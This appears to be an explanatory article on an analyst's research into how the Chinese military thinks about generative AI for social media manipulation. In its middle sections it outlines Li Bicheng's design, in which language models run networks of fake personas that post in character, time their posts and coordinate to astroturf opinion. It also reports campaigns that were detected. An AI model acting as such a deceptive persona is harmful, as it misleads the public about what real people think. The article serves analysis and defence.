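# Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga on the Chinese military, generative AI and social media manipulation

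## Who is Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, and what does he study?

Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga is a China analyst who studies how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), thinks about influencing foreign opinion, especially on social media. He has done most of this work at RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation with many defence clients. His best-known argument concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. He and his co-authors hold that large language models, which produce text, could let the PLA create very large numbers of convincing fake people online.

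A few terms recur in this field. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target audience believes or does, openly or covertly. Social media manipulation is artificial intervention by any actor in the discussion on social platforms. One common form is astroturfing, the use of fake accounts to make an opinion look more widely held than it is. Social bots are accounts run wholly or partly by software. Chinese officials use the gentler phrase "public opinion guidance" for steering opinion at home or abroad. Attribution means establishing which actor is behind an account or campaign. It is very difficult, which explains a good deal about how Beauchamp-Mustafaga works.

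### Career and main works

Beauchamp-Mustafaga's early work was on China's policy toward North Korea, the topic of both theses for his dual master's degree at the London School of Economics and Peking University. While he was finishing the degree, 38 North, a website on North Korean affairs, listed him among its authors. He later edited China Brief, a biweekly Jamestown Foundation publication that draws on Chinese-language sources, and then joined RAND. An undated Korea Economic Institute biography lists him as an associate policy researcher there and a professor at RAND's graduate school. By February 2024, when he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, he was a policy researcher. The commission's biography notes that he lived in China for more than three years, and its list of his research interests does not include social media.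 But the author note to an article he co-wrote for Time magazine gives Chinese strategies for social media manipulation as his focus. He wrote that article with William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND and his regular co-author on AI.

He published most of his writing on influence operations between 2019 and 2024. In an early article for China Brief, *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019), he wrote about a new PLA concept. Two studies centred on Taiwan followed. For *Chinese Disinformation Efforts on Social Media*, Harold, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Hornung (2021) drew on Chinese writings and more than two dozen interviews. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun (2021) focused on the writings of one Chinese unit in *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan*. His 224-page solo study, *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (2023), came out on 1 June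 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's Information Operations Are Heating Up*. He had finished the research in December 2021, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga's work turned to generative AI in September 2023 with *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media Manipulation 3.0*, a paper by Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues. He then testified to the commission in *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024). A 183-page report by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues followed, which examines Li Bicheng, a PLA-linked researcher who was designing automated manipulation years before ChatGPT. His latest item on the subject appears to be *Generative AI's Potential Role in Information Warfare*, a November 2024 RAND video with Marcellino and Narayanan.

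Since then he has moved to other questions about the PLA. Dale-Huang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) wrote about biology in *Chinese Military Thinking at the Crossroads of Biological Security, Biotechnology, and Global Health*. In October 2025, Defense News covered a RAND report he co-wrote on whether the PLA will let junior commanders make more decisions themselves, in *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025). The most recent item is a February 2026 RAND primer he wrote with Burdette, Mei and four others, *Understanding China's National Security Decisionmaking*.

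### Inputs and outputs

Much research on Chinese manipulation starts from already detected posts and accounts. Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls these observed campaigns "outputs". He is more interested in the "inputs" that come before a campaign: doctrine, research papers, stated aims and technical designs. He told the commission that working backwards from outputs is always incomplete and after the fact.

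Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun made the case more fully, with Taiwan as their example. They wrote that Taiwanese and Western analysts had examined the false stories and their effect on voters but had largely neglected what the Chinese military had published on the subject. The PLA calls its new concept *renzhi yu zuozhan*, "cognitive domain operations", but a Taiwanese scholar had written *renzhi lingyu zuozhan* and a Taiwanese defence institute *renzhi zuozhan*. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun took this to mean that neither was looking at the right PLA sources. A variant term is weak evidence of what someone has read, but a search for the wrong phrase will miss the PLA's articles.

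Beauchamp-Mustafaga works from Chinese military books, journal articles, media reports and patent filings. None is authoritative alone, as he says in the 2023 study, but together they show where PLA writers agree (on the aims of psychological warfare, for instance) and where they disagree (on how to conduct it). These sources can establish that people in the PLA are interested in something, what they hope to achieve with it and how they would build it, but not that a commander read the article, paid for the system or gave an order, let alone that an operation changed anyone's mind. Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledges that he often cannot tell whether the most ambitious authors represent mainstream PLA thought or are outliers competing for resources. He also found PLA authors publishing the same text twice under different titles, so counting articles can exaggerate how many people hold a view.

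To learn about effects, he also had to look at outputs. Harold and colleagues concluded from their interviews and documents that China was using Taiwan as a test bed for disinformation, with mixed and somewhat limited results, mostly in politics. They found no substantial disinformation attacks on Singapore, the Philippines or Japan. This research dates from 2019.

### From the Three Warfares to the cognitive domain

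The PLA developed its older framework for influence, the Three Warfares, in the mid-2000s. It consists of psychological warfare, public opinion warfare and legal warfare. Work on social media generally fell under public opinion warfare, as "online public opinion warfare".

In the 2023 study, Beauchamp-Mustafaga reads PLA researchers as describing psychological warfare as a five-step process. The attacker collects information on the target, creates content and transmits it. The target then processes the content internally, and feedback on its effects returns to the attacker. Each new technology helps with particular steps. Big data is most useful for collection and feedback. Information processing, which includes making deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), helps with creating content. Cognitive modelling, an attempt to understand or even predict how an adversary's leaders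 make decisions, applies mainly to the target's internal processing. PLA writers also remained interested in some older ideas, including sonic weapons, subliminal messaging and holograms.

He thought most of these capabilities would be unlikely to change China's strategic behaviour fundamentally if it acquired them. He worried more about misplaced confidence. Even if the technology did not work, Chinese leaders who believed it could predict an adversary's decisions might think a crisis perfectly manageable, and might respond unpredictably once the adversary did something else.

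From the late 2010s, PLA writers increasingly adopted a newer concept, cognitive domain operations, for using technology to shape how an adversary thinks and decides. The concept reflects a change in how they divide the battlefield. PLA thinkers used to speak of land, sea and air, and added space and cyber in the 1990s. Now they speak of physical, information and cognitive domains, and one group of researchers, many of them specialists in influence operations, argues that the cognitive domain is the new focus of war. As Beauchamp-Mustafaga reconstructs their reasoning, the PLA hopes to win with as little physical destruction as possible, so ending the war depends on a psychological decision to give up by an enemy whose forces are still partly intact.

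He cautioned the commission that this was "not yet the official PLA view". The 2020 version of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defense University, lists space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as new domains of warfare, but not cognition. The PLA's official dictionary does not define the cognitive terms either, but this is weaker evidence because the dictionary dates from 2011, before the terms became popular. In 2024, Smith and colleagues still wrote only that the concept looked ready to replace, "or at least supplement", the Three Warfares (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

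Cognitive domain operations have four aspects:

- "Reading the brain" is understanding how others think.
- "Controlling the brain" is influencing, or even controlling, an adversary's thinking and behaviour.
- "Resembling the brain" is taking the human brain as a model for better computers.
- "Strengthening the brain" is improving the cognition and performance of one's own side.

Social media manipulation fits best under control, with reading as preparation for it. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga's practical example of control is physical, nonlethal directed-energy weapons like the US military's Active Denial System. The term "cognitive domain" is so broad that a PLA article about it may have nothing to do with social media.

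The concept is also part of a larger programme that the PLA calls "intelligentization", which means building AI into how it fights. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) describe three stages in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study that Beauchamp-Mustafaga did not co-author. Mechanization gave the PLA modern weapons in quantity. Informatization connected those weapons and collected data from them. Intelligentization adds AI because people cannot handle that much data fast enough. Beauchamp-Mustafaga places the Three Warfares in the second stage and sees cognitive domain operations as an update for the third.

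Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles that PLA-linked journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. The most prominent use they found was AI for "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, followed by AI for logistics. They treat cognitive warfare as one of several uses to watch as the PLA gets more advanced AI. They deliberately chose a different angle, noting that earlier work, including Beauchamp-Mustafaga's, had already covered generative AI in cognitive warfare, so their findings don't show that PLA interest in influence has faded. Their study still helps put his work in proportion, since a reader who knew only that work could easily suppose that the PLA wanted AI mainly for persuasion.

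### Fear of subversion

PLA researchers often credit the US military with the idea that the mind is a domain of war. In a 2019 article for China Brief, Beauchamp-Mustafaga gave considerable weight to that influence and to the CCP leadership's belief that Washington had used social media to foment revolutions against authoritarian governments. By 2024 his emphasis had shifted, and he told the commission that the PLA's interest is fundamentally about keeping the CCP in power, which is the PLA's first priority as the party's armed wing.

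The party had long feared that foreign information might weaken its control over the Chinese public, a problem it described with euphemisms such as "ideological security" and "cultural security". The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, gave it a concrete example of the danger, as protesters organised through social media and authoritarian governments fell. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Chinese officers and officials concluded that social media was a threat to them and that they needed to study how to influence perceptions and behaviour themselves.

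This history helps explain how Chinese leaders can regard their own operations as defensive. If they see American messages about democracy as an attack on the party's rule, they can see a covert campaign against those messages as a response. The US Defense Department describes the Chinese view in similar terms, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga quotes its description with approval. He adds that PLA writers often retell public reports of real American influence operations, which they take as support for their suspicions. He does not accept the defensive framing as an excuse. PLA authors usually write about the threat from others, but he says this should not reassure anyone about what the PLA may do.

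### Base 311 and Taiwan's 2018 elections

Taiwan was the most direct test of the inputs method. Base 311 is the only PLA operational unit publicly known to specialise in influence operations, and it has historically targeted Taiwan. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun followed its thinking largely through articles by staff of the Huayi Broadcasting Company, which the analyst Mark Stokes believes is probably a subordinate unit of the base that presents itself as a business.

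In 2011 an online editor at Huayi surveyed Taiwan's social media and recommended working through opinion leaders. Three years later, writers from Huayi and Base 311's main radio channel still treated Facebook and Twitter mostly as aids to radio propaganda. Events in Taiwan changed that. The Sunflower Movement, a 2014 protest against a trade agreement with China, spread online, and Ko Wen-je won the Taipei mayoralty that year with a skilful social media campaign. After the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as pro-independence, won the January 2016 election, Huayi staff called for more awareness of "online public opinion intervention". In 2017 a graduate student outside the base, at a PLA institute in Nanjing, warned that a single sentence in a northern mainland style would give away someone posting in a Taiwanese forum.

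The central document is an October 2018 paper on the equipment needed for cognitive domain operations, by researchers from Base 311 and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The researchers named Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging app, as platforms to explore. They wanted faster research on synthetic voices and on tracking internet users' mood with big data, and they suggested secretly renting or sharing existing channels. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun read the paper as an apparent proposal for fake content tailored to particular audiences.

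Taiwan held local elections the following month. Taiwanese officials, including some from the National Security Bureau, blamed the PLA's Strategic Support Force, to which Base 311 then belonged, for disinformation around the vote. They published no specific evidence, and when Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun wrote in April 2021, Taiwan had not released any declassified account like the American ones on Russian interference in 2016. The 2019 article had cited the Taiwan case as evidence that the PLA was turning to offence. In 2021, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun concluded more cautiously that the PLA "prepared for and may have executed" a covert campaign.

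Even the claim about preparation needs some care. In 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga called it likely that the paper reflected preparations for the 2018 vote, and gave three grounds: Taiwan's accusation, Base 311's traditional focus and the mention of platforms popular in Taiwan. The first of these is the very claim that lacks public proof. The other two show that a unit whose job is Taiwan was thinking seriously about the platforms Taiwanese people use. The paper's authors also complained of "little research" on the necessary technology, which is an odd thing to publish a month before an election if the tools were ready. (Journals are slow, and the authors may have written it much earlier.)

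On 19 April 2024, eleven weeks after his testimony, the PLA abolished the Strategic Support Force and turned its parts into three arms under the Central Military Commission, the top body of the Chinese armed forces. *The Cyberspace Force* (Costello, 2025) places psychological warfare in one of these arms, under a nationwide Cyberspace Operations Base that also handles offensive cyber operations and electronic warfare. Base 311 is probably there now. The change may be smaller than it looks, since cyber, electronic and psychological warfare were already together in one component of the old force, according to NDU Press (2025).

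## How would AI-run manipulation work, and what did Li Bicheng design?

In 2018 the researchers at Base 311 were asking for tools that barely existed. When Marcellino and colleagues began drafting their paper in February 2023, ChatGPT was under three months old and could write a fluent post in almost any voice. In their opening scenario, the reader has an online friend who is actually software, as are hundreds or thousands of other people the reader has met online. The friend shares the reader's hobby, posts dog pictures, gets American jokes and may write in Pittsburgh dialect. It occasionally mentions politics, but never enough to seem like a campaigner.

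This is astroturfing, the use of generative AI on social media that worries them most. A foreign government could distort a democratic debate without winning any argument, by misleading people about what their fellow citizens think.

### Three generations

Marcellino and colleagues sort social media manipulation into three generations by the technology behind the content. Generation 1.0 consisted of simple programs that posted mostly human-written text. The accounts posted continuously, could not hold a conversation and were easy to spot.

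Generation 2.0 used early machine learning. Its bots filled out their profiles with material from the internet, were active at plausible hours and could reply to people to a limited extent. AI also began to improve the content. Early in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, for instance, a deepfake video seemed to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian forces to surrender.

Generation 3.0 uses generative AI to produce tailored text and images for very large numbers of accounts, and perhaps to decide when those accounts post. The boundaries between generations are partly a matter of judgement. The authors acknowledge in a note that deepfakes are technically generative AI too, but place them in 2.0 because they regard large language models as substantially different.

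Before generation 3.0, an operator had to choose between convincing content and cheap content. Convincing posts required human writers, who had to be paid for more hours as the number of posts grew. Programs could post without limit, but their repetition often helped platforms find the network. In October 2023, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino judged in *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* that people were still ultimately running a large Chinese network that Meta had described, with click farms in Vietnam and Brazil boosting its reach.

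A language model replaces most of this labour. The operator pays to adapt a model and set up the network, and then pays for the computing power each post uses. A post from a model should cost far less than one from a paid writer. Marcellino and colleagues go too far when they write that costs do not increase with scale after setup, since they themselves put the cost of running ChatGPT at perhaps $100,000 a day.

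Their central claim is that generative AI most improves "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". It can also produce better lies, but they call this an incremental improvement. Propagandists could always write a good false story, but they could not easily support it with thousands of fake people who seemed to have reached the same opinion on their own, each with a family, a job and a way of talking that stayed believable when someone replied.

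Marcellino and colleagues separate generating content from delivering it, which limits the claim. An operator still has to acquire fake accounts, which has never been very hard, and get people to read the posts. Making memes and gaming a platform's algorithm may still need human insight, and a believable post may not influence anyone. They also thought that bots might give themselves away in long conversations, but this caveat is dated because models could soon take in much more text at a time. The limit was two to four pages when they started drafting and reportedly 40 a few months later.

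### What the PLA lacks

The argument applies especially well to the PLA because its own researchers routinely complain that it has too few people who know foreign languages and cultures. Google Translate and Baidu Translate can handle simple translation, but sounding like a member of the society is harder. Marcellino and colleagues argue that China's Great Firewall, which blocks much of the foreign internet, has also kept the PLA from knowing American society well enough to match Russia's 2016 operation. A language model trained on vast amounts of everyday writing could supply some of the missing familiarity. The PLA would still need suitable data, though, and its information warfare researchers have complained that the organisation shares little of it internally.

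Marcellino and colleagues review seven tactics that China has used against Taiwan, describing the weakness of each and the likely effect of generative AI. China has paid Taiwanese influencers to promote its views, though blatant one-off messages were sometimes easy to identify. They expect this tactic to matter less, because China will not need to pay others for viral content if it can generate convincing text itself. They expect the use of bots in astroturfing to increase dramatically. China has largely relied on people to write the comments, which limits quality and scale, but generative AI would let bots write comments that readers could hardly tell from human ones. Fake testimonials have so far appeared mostly on state media and seemed scripted, but a model could write large numbers of them for many kinds of speaker.

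The forecast about bots is more convincing than the one about influencers, because influencers provide an audience as well as words, and a language model has no followers of its own. Marcellino and colleagues also concede that they do not know exactly how much a labour shortage had held China back. If the shortage was not the main obstacle, ending it will change less than they expect.

### Li Bicheng's papers

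Marcellino and colleagues cite Li Bicheng as evidence that someone in the PLA wanted such a system, since the technology's fit with a shortage does not show this by itself. Li worked at PLA research institutions before becoming a professor at Huaqiao University, a civilian institution. *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Social Media Manipulation* (Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2024) dates this midcareer move to 2016.

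Huaqiao University lists seven of Li's papers on its website, most of them on technical problems such as image retrieval and telling apart people who share a name. Two are about "online public opinion struggle" and appeared in *National Defense Technology*, a journal from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Xi Jinping called for a "public opinion struggle" in a 2013 speech, according to Yang (2024), in *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns*.

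In one of the two papers, Li proposed a model for a system of struggle and called for the ability to conduct "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance". Marcellino and colleagues date the paper to October 2016, but the university gives 2015, which would put it before Li's move. In *网络舆论斗争的全域一体化联合作战*, Li (2016) then applied the military idea of joint operations, in which different forces fight together, to the same struggle.

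In June 2019 Li and two co-authors, one of them from Base 311, published a model of "intelligent agents" for guiding online opinion. They complained that the generation of posts was "mechanized without regard for personality, occupation, and age differences", which made the posts easy to identify and delete. In October 2020 Li and three others diagrammed the system in a paper about simulating this kind of guidance. In January 2023 he and Gong Zhenkai published research on controlling the emotion in generated text. Marcellino and colleagues class this work as generation 2.0 because it used a version of BERT, an older Google language model.

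They credit Li with accurately predicting the capability that the most effective manipulation would need. Beauchamp-Mustafaga went a little further when he told the commission that Li "essentially foresaw the rise of generative AI". The more modest claim fits the evidence better. Li saw that the system lacked a program that could write in character, years before anyone could download one, but that does not mean he knew someone was about to invent it.

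### One order through the system

The 2019 model has five capabilities. Suppose that a command centre wants a trade agreement with China to look popular in Taiwan.

1. **Receive orders.** The centre sends the system an account of what people are saying online, with an order that sets the topic, style and emotional tone. People still decide what the campaign is for, and Marcellino and colleagues give language models no role here.
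2. **Generate posts.** The system selects a suitable model and writes posts with particular character traits, so that a fruit farmer and a student do not praise the agreement in the same words. Language models can most clearly take over this step.
3. **Adapt timing and method.** If an argument against the agreement starts to spread, the system changes when its accounts post or how they approach the subject. A language model might do this, since it can plan, act and revise its plan.
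4. **Publish.** Each account posts in keeping with its set habits and the chosen timing. A language model might handle this too.
5. **Coordinate agents.** The agents behind the accounts work together, so that the farmer and the student act as parts of one campaign. Again, a language model might direct them.

Marcellino and colleagues were sure only that language models could do the writing. For timing, publishing and coordination, they relied on early research into models that could act on their own. Their caution was reasonable in May 2023, but language models now routinely plan and carry out long tasks.

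In the 2020 diagram, as they reproduce it, trained models feed a post generator while a separate process selects the timing and method. A delivery and coordination stage then sends the posts to "various websites". The diagram has no box for acquiring accounts or checking whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

### The full study of Li

The RAND report on Li, published on 1 October 2024, draws on a much larger body of work. Yang counts more than 220 articles in Chinese journals and more than 20 English-language conference papers. Smith and colleagues place Li in a longer history that runs from renewed zeal for propaganda, especially online (2013 to 2016), through early experiments with manipulating foreign social media (2017 and 2018), to a "full embrace" (2019 to 2023). By this chronology, Li was proposing a system before the experiments began.

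Yang reports a six-step process from Li's research that covers more stages than the 2019 model, which started later, with an order from a command centre that already knew the state of public opinion. In the six-step process, the operator gathers key information, chooses which media to use, produces content for each platform and selects the timing and method of delivery. The message then spreads through several sources until it becomes a "hot spot", and the operator continues to shape the discussion.

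Li saw a wide gap between his plans and Chinese practice. In a 2023 study he wrote that artificial posting remained inefficient and that China still had to rely on human labour. He hoped AI could replace the "50 Cent Army", the online commenters who supposedly earned half a yuan for each pro-party post. His design was only partly automatic, though, and Smith and colleagues devote a section to the role it gave people.

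They also found work on testing, which is not among the five capabilities. According to Yang, CCP-sponsored researchers are developing a simulated environment, or "supernetwork", to test whether generated content moves opinion in the intended direction. It combines real-world data with cognitive science and network modelling. A simulated public is much easier to experiment on than a real one, but the results are only useful if the simulated people change their minds for the same reasons as real people. That is hard to establish, and if the PLA trusted the simulation too much, it could develop the misplaced confidence that Beauchamp-Mustafaga warned about in his 2023 study.

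Smith and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were already good enough to run Li's system and that China could probably deploy it. Models have improved much since then, so the technical part of their conclusion is more likely to be right now.

### Can one researcher stand for an army?

Li no longer claims any PLA affiliation, but Marcellino and colleagues still call him a Chinese military researcher. They infer from his work with PLA co-authors that he has likely kept his ties. Beauchamp-Mustafaga later gave continued PLA funding as another reason. The 2023 paper offers less support for that claim. The only grants it lists come from the National Social Science Fund, and its authors describe them as Chinese government funding, without mentioning the PLA.

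The co-authors are better evidence. Li, a professor, designed the system with someone from the PLA's own influence unit and published it in a military university's journal. That makes him hardly an outsider, though it doesn't show that he was carrying out an assignment. Marcellino and colleagues also treat the timing of the 2019 paper, which came out soon after Taiwan's accusation about the 2018 elections, as a sign of Li's "special importance". The timing adds little, because there is no public evidence for the accusation.

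The word "guidance" is also ambiguous, because it can mean steering opinion at home. Li's five capabilities would work the same way if the topic were a chemical plant in a Chinese city instead of the trade agreement. Base 311's 2018 paper at least named the foreign platforms it was referring to.

Still, there are good reasons to think that Li had foreign audiences in mind, though they don't rule out domestic use. His earliest paper on the subject referred to struggle and deception, and his co-author's unit has historically targeted Taiwan. The complaint about deleted posts also makes more sense abroad, since a government has little reason to fear that platforms it controls will delete its messages. Smith and colleagues, who worked from many more of his papers, present evidence on generating disinformation and manipulating foreign social media, and on his interest in American platforms and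 their role in US politics.

RAND has used two captions for the 2020 diagram. In September 2023, Marcellino and colleagues used "PLA Researchers' Vision for Generative AI–Driven Social Media Manipulation". When Beauchamp-Mustafaga reproduced it for the commission five months later, he wrote "PLA Researcher's Vision for AI-Driven Social Media Manipulation". The later caption is more accurate. The 2023 paper itself notes that large language models were not available for Li's 2019 research, and even his January 2023 experiment used an older kind of model.

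Marcellino and colleagues say that Li has likely helped the PLA use AI in information warfare, which is already a lot to infer from published designs. Press accounts can go much further. Yang wrote that Li "is believed to be at least partly responsible for managing these campaigns".

They present Li as an illustration of what the PLA "may be dreaming of", and Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that "at least some in the PLA" were very likely ready to seize on generative AI. Neither statement shows that Li's design is PLA policy.

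Evidence of PLA interest also comes from sources other than Li. In 2018 two authors from Huayi, the broadcasting company linked to Base 311, wrote what Marcellino and colleagues consider a likely guide to manipulating Facebook. It recommended joining ordinary online communities long before raising politics. In 2022 two PLA researchers called for social bots to drown out critics on an enemy's networks. Smith and colleagues devote a chapter to other Chinese writing on the subject and discuss the Foreign Ministry's interest in it. GoLaxy, a Chinese company, says that front-line units of the Strategic Support Force have used parts of its system for steering opinion.

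Li seems unusual mainly for the detail of his design. Another article like his would add little to what is known about Chinese intentions. A more telling sign, which Marcellino and colleagues suggest watching for, would be a Chinese language model that focuses on Taiwanese text, such as posts from PTT, Taiwan's equivalent of Reddit.

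## Is the Chinese military using generative AI to influence opinion?

Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 1 February 2024 that he had "no direct evidence" that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations. He said some PLA researchers clearly understood what the technology could do for such operations, and other parts of the Chinese state had begun to use it.

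Nearly three years later, companies, journalists and researchers have described several Chinese campaigns that use generative AI. They have linked these campaigns to police, private contractors or the Chinese state in general, but not to the PLA.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga gave three possible explanations for the lack of evidence. Open sources might not reveal what the PLA was doing, the PLA might be slow to adopt a new technology, or it might have decided that generative AI was not worth pursuing. Researchers in the Strategic Support Force, who would probably help to build such a system, had published relatively little on the subject. This suggested that little was happening, but researchers may also stop publishing once serious work begins.

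Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought the PLA had the means. It could use a free model such as Falcon or the leaked version of Meta's LLaMA, or get around OpenAI's restrictions on users in China. Even the original ChatGPT would have been good enough for its basic needs.

### What PLA authors wrote about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but PLA writers seem to have largely ignored it until March 2023. Most of them then applied it to tactics they already knew.

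The main one was the large network of social bots. In April 2023 a leading researcher at an institute that supplies command systems to the PLA wrote, with two co-authors, that bots based on ChatGPT could post, reply and hold long conversations. They predicted that bots given "personalities, positions and tendencies" would be better hidden and more influential than human-run astroturfing. Marcellino and colleagues made much the same argument five months later.

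PLA authors also discussed publicly available models that slowly shift their users' values. They mostly saw this as a threat, since a model trained on Western text would spread Western values to its users. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA author who proposed deliberately building a biased Chinese model. He pointed out that China might not need to, because its rules already require public models to censor political content, which pushes them toward the party's narratives.

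A third tactic was to weaken popular support for an adversary's leaders, which resembles an older PLA idea called "public opinion decapitation". One author explained that generative AI could forge a politician's face, voice and emotions. He cited alleged US efforts to use AI to "demonize" Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela as an example of such an attack.

Some authors wanted to target individuals with "precision cognitive attacks", in which software works out a person's preferences from big data and produces content to match. The same tools could strengthen "information cocoons", bubbles of like-minded people, to divide a society.

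Beauchamp-Mustafaga's survey relies on fewer sources than this range of ideas suggests. According to his footnotes, his main quotations on precision attacks, information cocoons and the slow shift in users' thinking all come from one June 2023 article by Chen Changxiao and three co-authors, as does the most openly offensive passage he found. The four also wrote that ChatGPT had improved deepfakes and so made offensive operations more covert, although ChatGPT produced only text at the time.

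Other PLA authors had doubts. Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, warned in March 2023 against both underestimating and overestimating the technology, and listed problems with training data, transparency and human confidence in the models. Another article pointed out that AI makes things up and struggles with cultural symbols, historical allusions and puns, which a fake account must get right to pass as a local. Beauchamp-Mustafaga still thought that generative AI would almost certainly help the PLA, because the PLA's own language skills were so poor.

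PLA researchers have long feared American subversion, and they widely believed that Washington was building generative AI tools to influence opinion or had already used them against China. One July 2023 article described an American "influence machine" that would combine generated content, personalised targeting and mass distribution. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reads these warnings as proof that PLA researchers understand the technology's potential. That is fair, but the warnings are not evidence that the researchers want to copy the American plans they describe.

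### The paper on American politicians

Beauchamp-Mustafaga's boldest claim about intent concerns US elections and relies heavily on one paper. In *Polarity Analysis of Dynamic Political Sentiments from Tweets with Deep Learning Method*, Chang, Wang and Zhang (2021) trained several models on Twitter posts by 21 prominent Americans and used them to classify 20 senators and governors. Two of the three researchers worked at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the third at the Strategic Support Force's space department. They report that their system was about 81 per cent accurate and judged political leanings correctly 75 per cent of the time. The best model was a version of BERT, the older kind of language model that Li Bicheng also used, so the paper is not about generative AI.

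Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that the research appeared designed to find politicians who might favour China, so that Beijing could support them and oppose their rivals. He called it the first open-source evidence of its kind.

The categories in the paper do not fit this reading well. One group contains Donald Trump and five people who had served in his administration. The names of the other three translate as "moderate opposition", "direct competitors" and "objective moderates". Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders, Nancy Pelosi and Adam Schiff are direct competitors, while Elizabeth Warren and Kamala Harris are objective moderates. The groups seem to describe where people stood in relation to Trump. They would help little in finding China's friends, since Mike Pompeo, one of Beijing's fiercest critics, is in the same group as Steven Mnuchin, who negotiated trade with it.

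The paper's stated aim was to help intelligence analysts judge where US politics and US-China relations were heading, something most governments would like to know. Chen (2022) discussed the paper in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, two years before Beauchamp-Mustafaga did. Chen placed it in a large body of work on sentiment in foreign languages and noted that such studies "do not explicitly describe offensive applications".

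Chen's reading is safer, because nothing in the paper shows that Chang and colleagues were sorting American politicians into friends and opponents for Chinese officials. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's reading has some independent support. A declassified US intelligence report concluded that China had tacitly approved efforts to influence a handful of races in the 2022 midterms, so some Chinese officials evidently did sort politicians this way.

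### Censors and the technology gap

Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought politics might hold the PLA back more than technology. Chinese experts had asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from, and it had answered "China". Even covert Chinese campaigns abroad apparently have to stay within the party's talking points, so an officer could get into trouble at home for what an unrestricted model writes. The PLA might therefore avoid generative AI, or it could develop politically reliable models, which would very likely perform worse.

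Other Chinese operators have since found ways to work around the problem. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked for cartoons attacking US tariffs and specified that the cartoons show only Trump, with no images of China or Xi Jinping. The users were clearly being politically cautious, but a line in the prompt was enough to address their concern. Censorship may be a bigger obstacle for systems that post without anyone checking the output.

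The technology gap has largely closed. According to the April 2023 article on bots, Chinese experts put companies such as Baidu and ByteDance two to three years behind ChatGPT, with the military industry further back. Beauchamp-Mustafaga warned in 2024 that this estimate might already be out of date. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) calls China competitive with the United States in developing large language models, and *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* (Cook, 2026) notes that American developers now use Chinese models widely.

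Many of these models are open, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. A Chinese operator no longer has to send its plans to an American company that might read them and close the account. OpenAI can only report on people who use its products, so its reports would miss a PLA unit running its own copy of a Chinese model.

### Who has been caught?

By the time of the testimony, there were three public reports of Chinese actors using generative AI for influence. Microsoft found suspected Chinese accounts using AI-made images from about March 2023, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga considered small-scale experimentation. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute described "Shadow Play", a pro-China YouTube campaign that used AI voiceovers and attracted an unusually large audience. Taiwanese officials named a specific agency, but not the PLA. They accused the Ministry of State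 Security, China's civilian intelligence service, of making videos with fake hosts to attack President Tsai Ing-wen before the January 2024 election.

Cases then became more frequent. In mid-2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably from China, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

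OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the most detailed look inside a Chinese operation. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

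The user's reports described "cyber special operations" with 300 operators in one province and equivalent teams in others, as well as experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm the staffing or the use of those models, but it found a rare hashtag from the reports on several platforms, which makes the link between the user and the campaign fairly strong. The operation still relied on a large workforce and was not very successful. By the user's count, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments.

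**Contractors.** In the June 2026 report, OpenAI traced a campaign against American data centres to people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. One of their internal reports recommended making Facebook personas seem trustworthy by posting about everyday life before using them to spread a message. The vocabulary of the users behind the tariff cartoons suggested a connection to the public security system, but OpenAI could not establish whom they worked for.

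GoLaxy is the best-known contractor because of leaked internal documents. The company ran influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) explains that GoLaxy builds profiles of its targets from social media and then approaches them through adaptable AI personas. This is close to what PLA authors meant by precision cognitive attacks.

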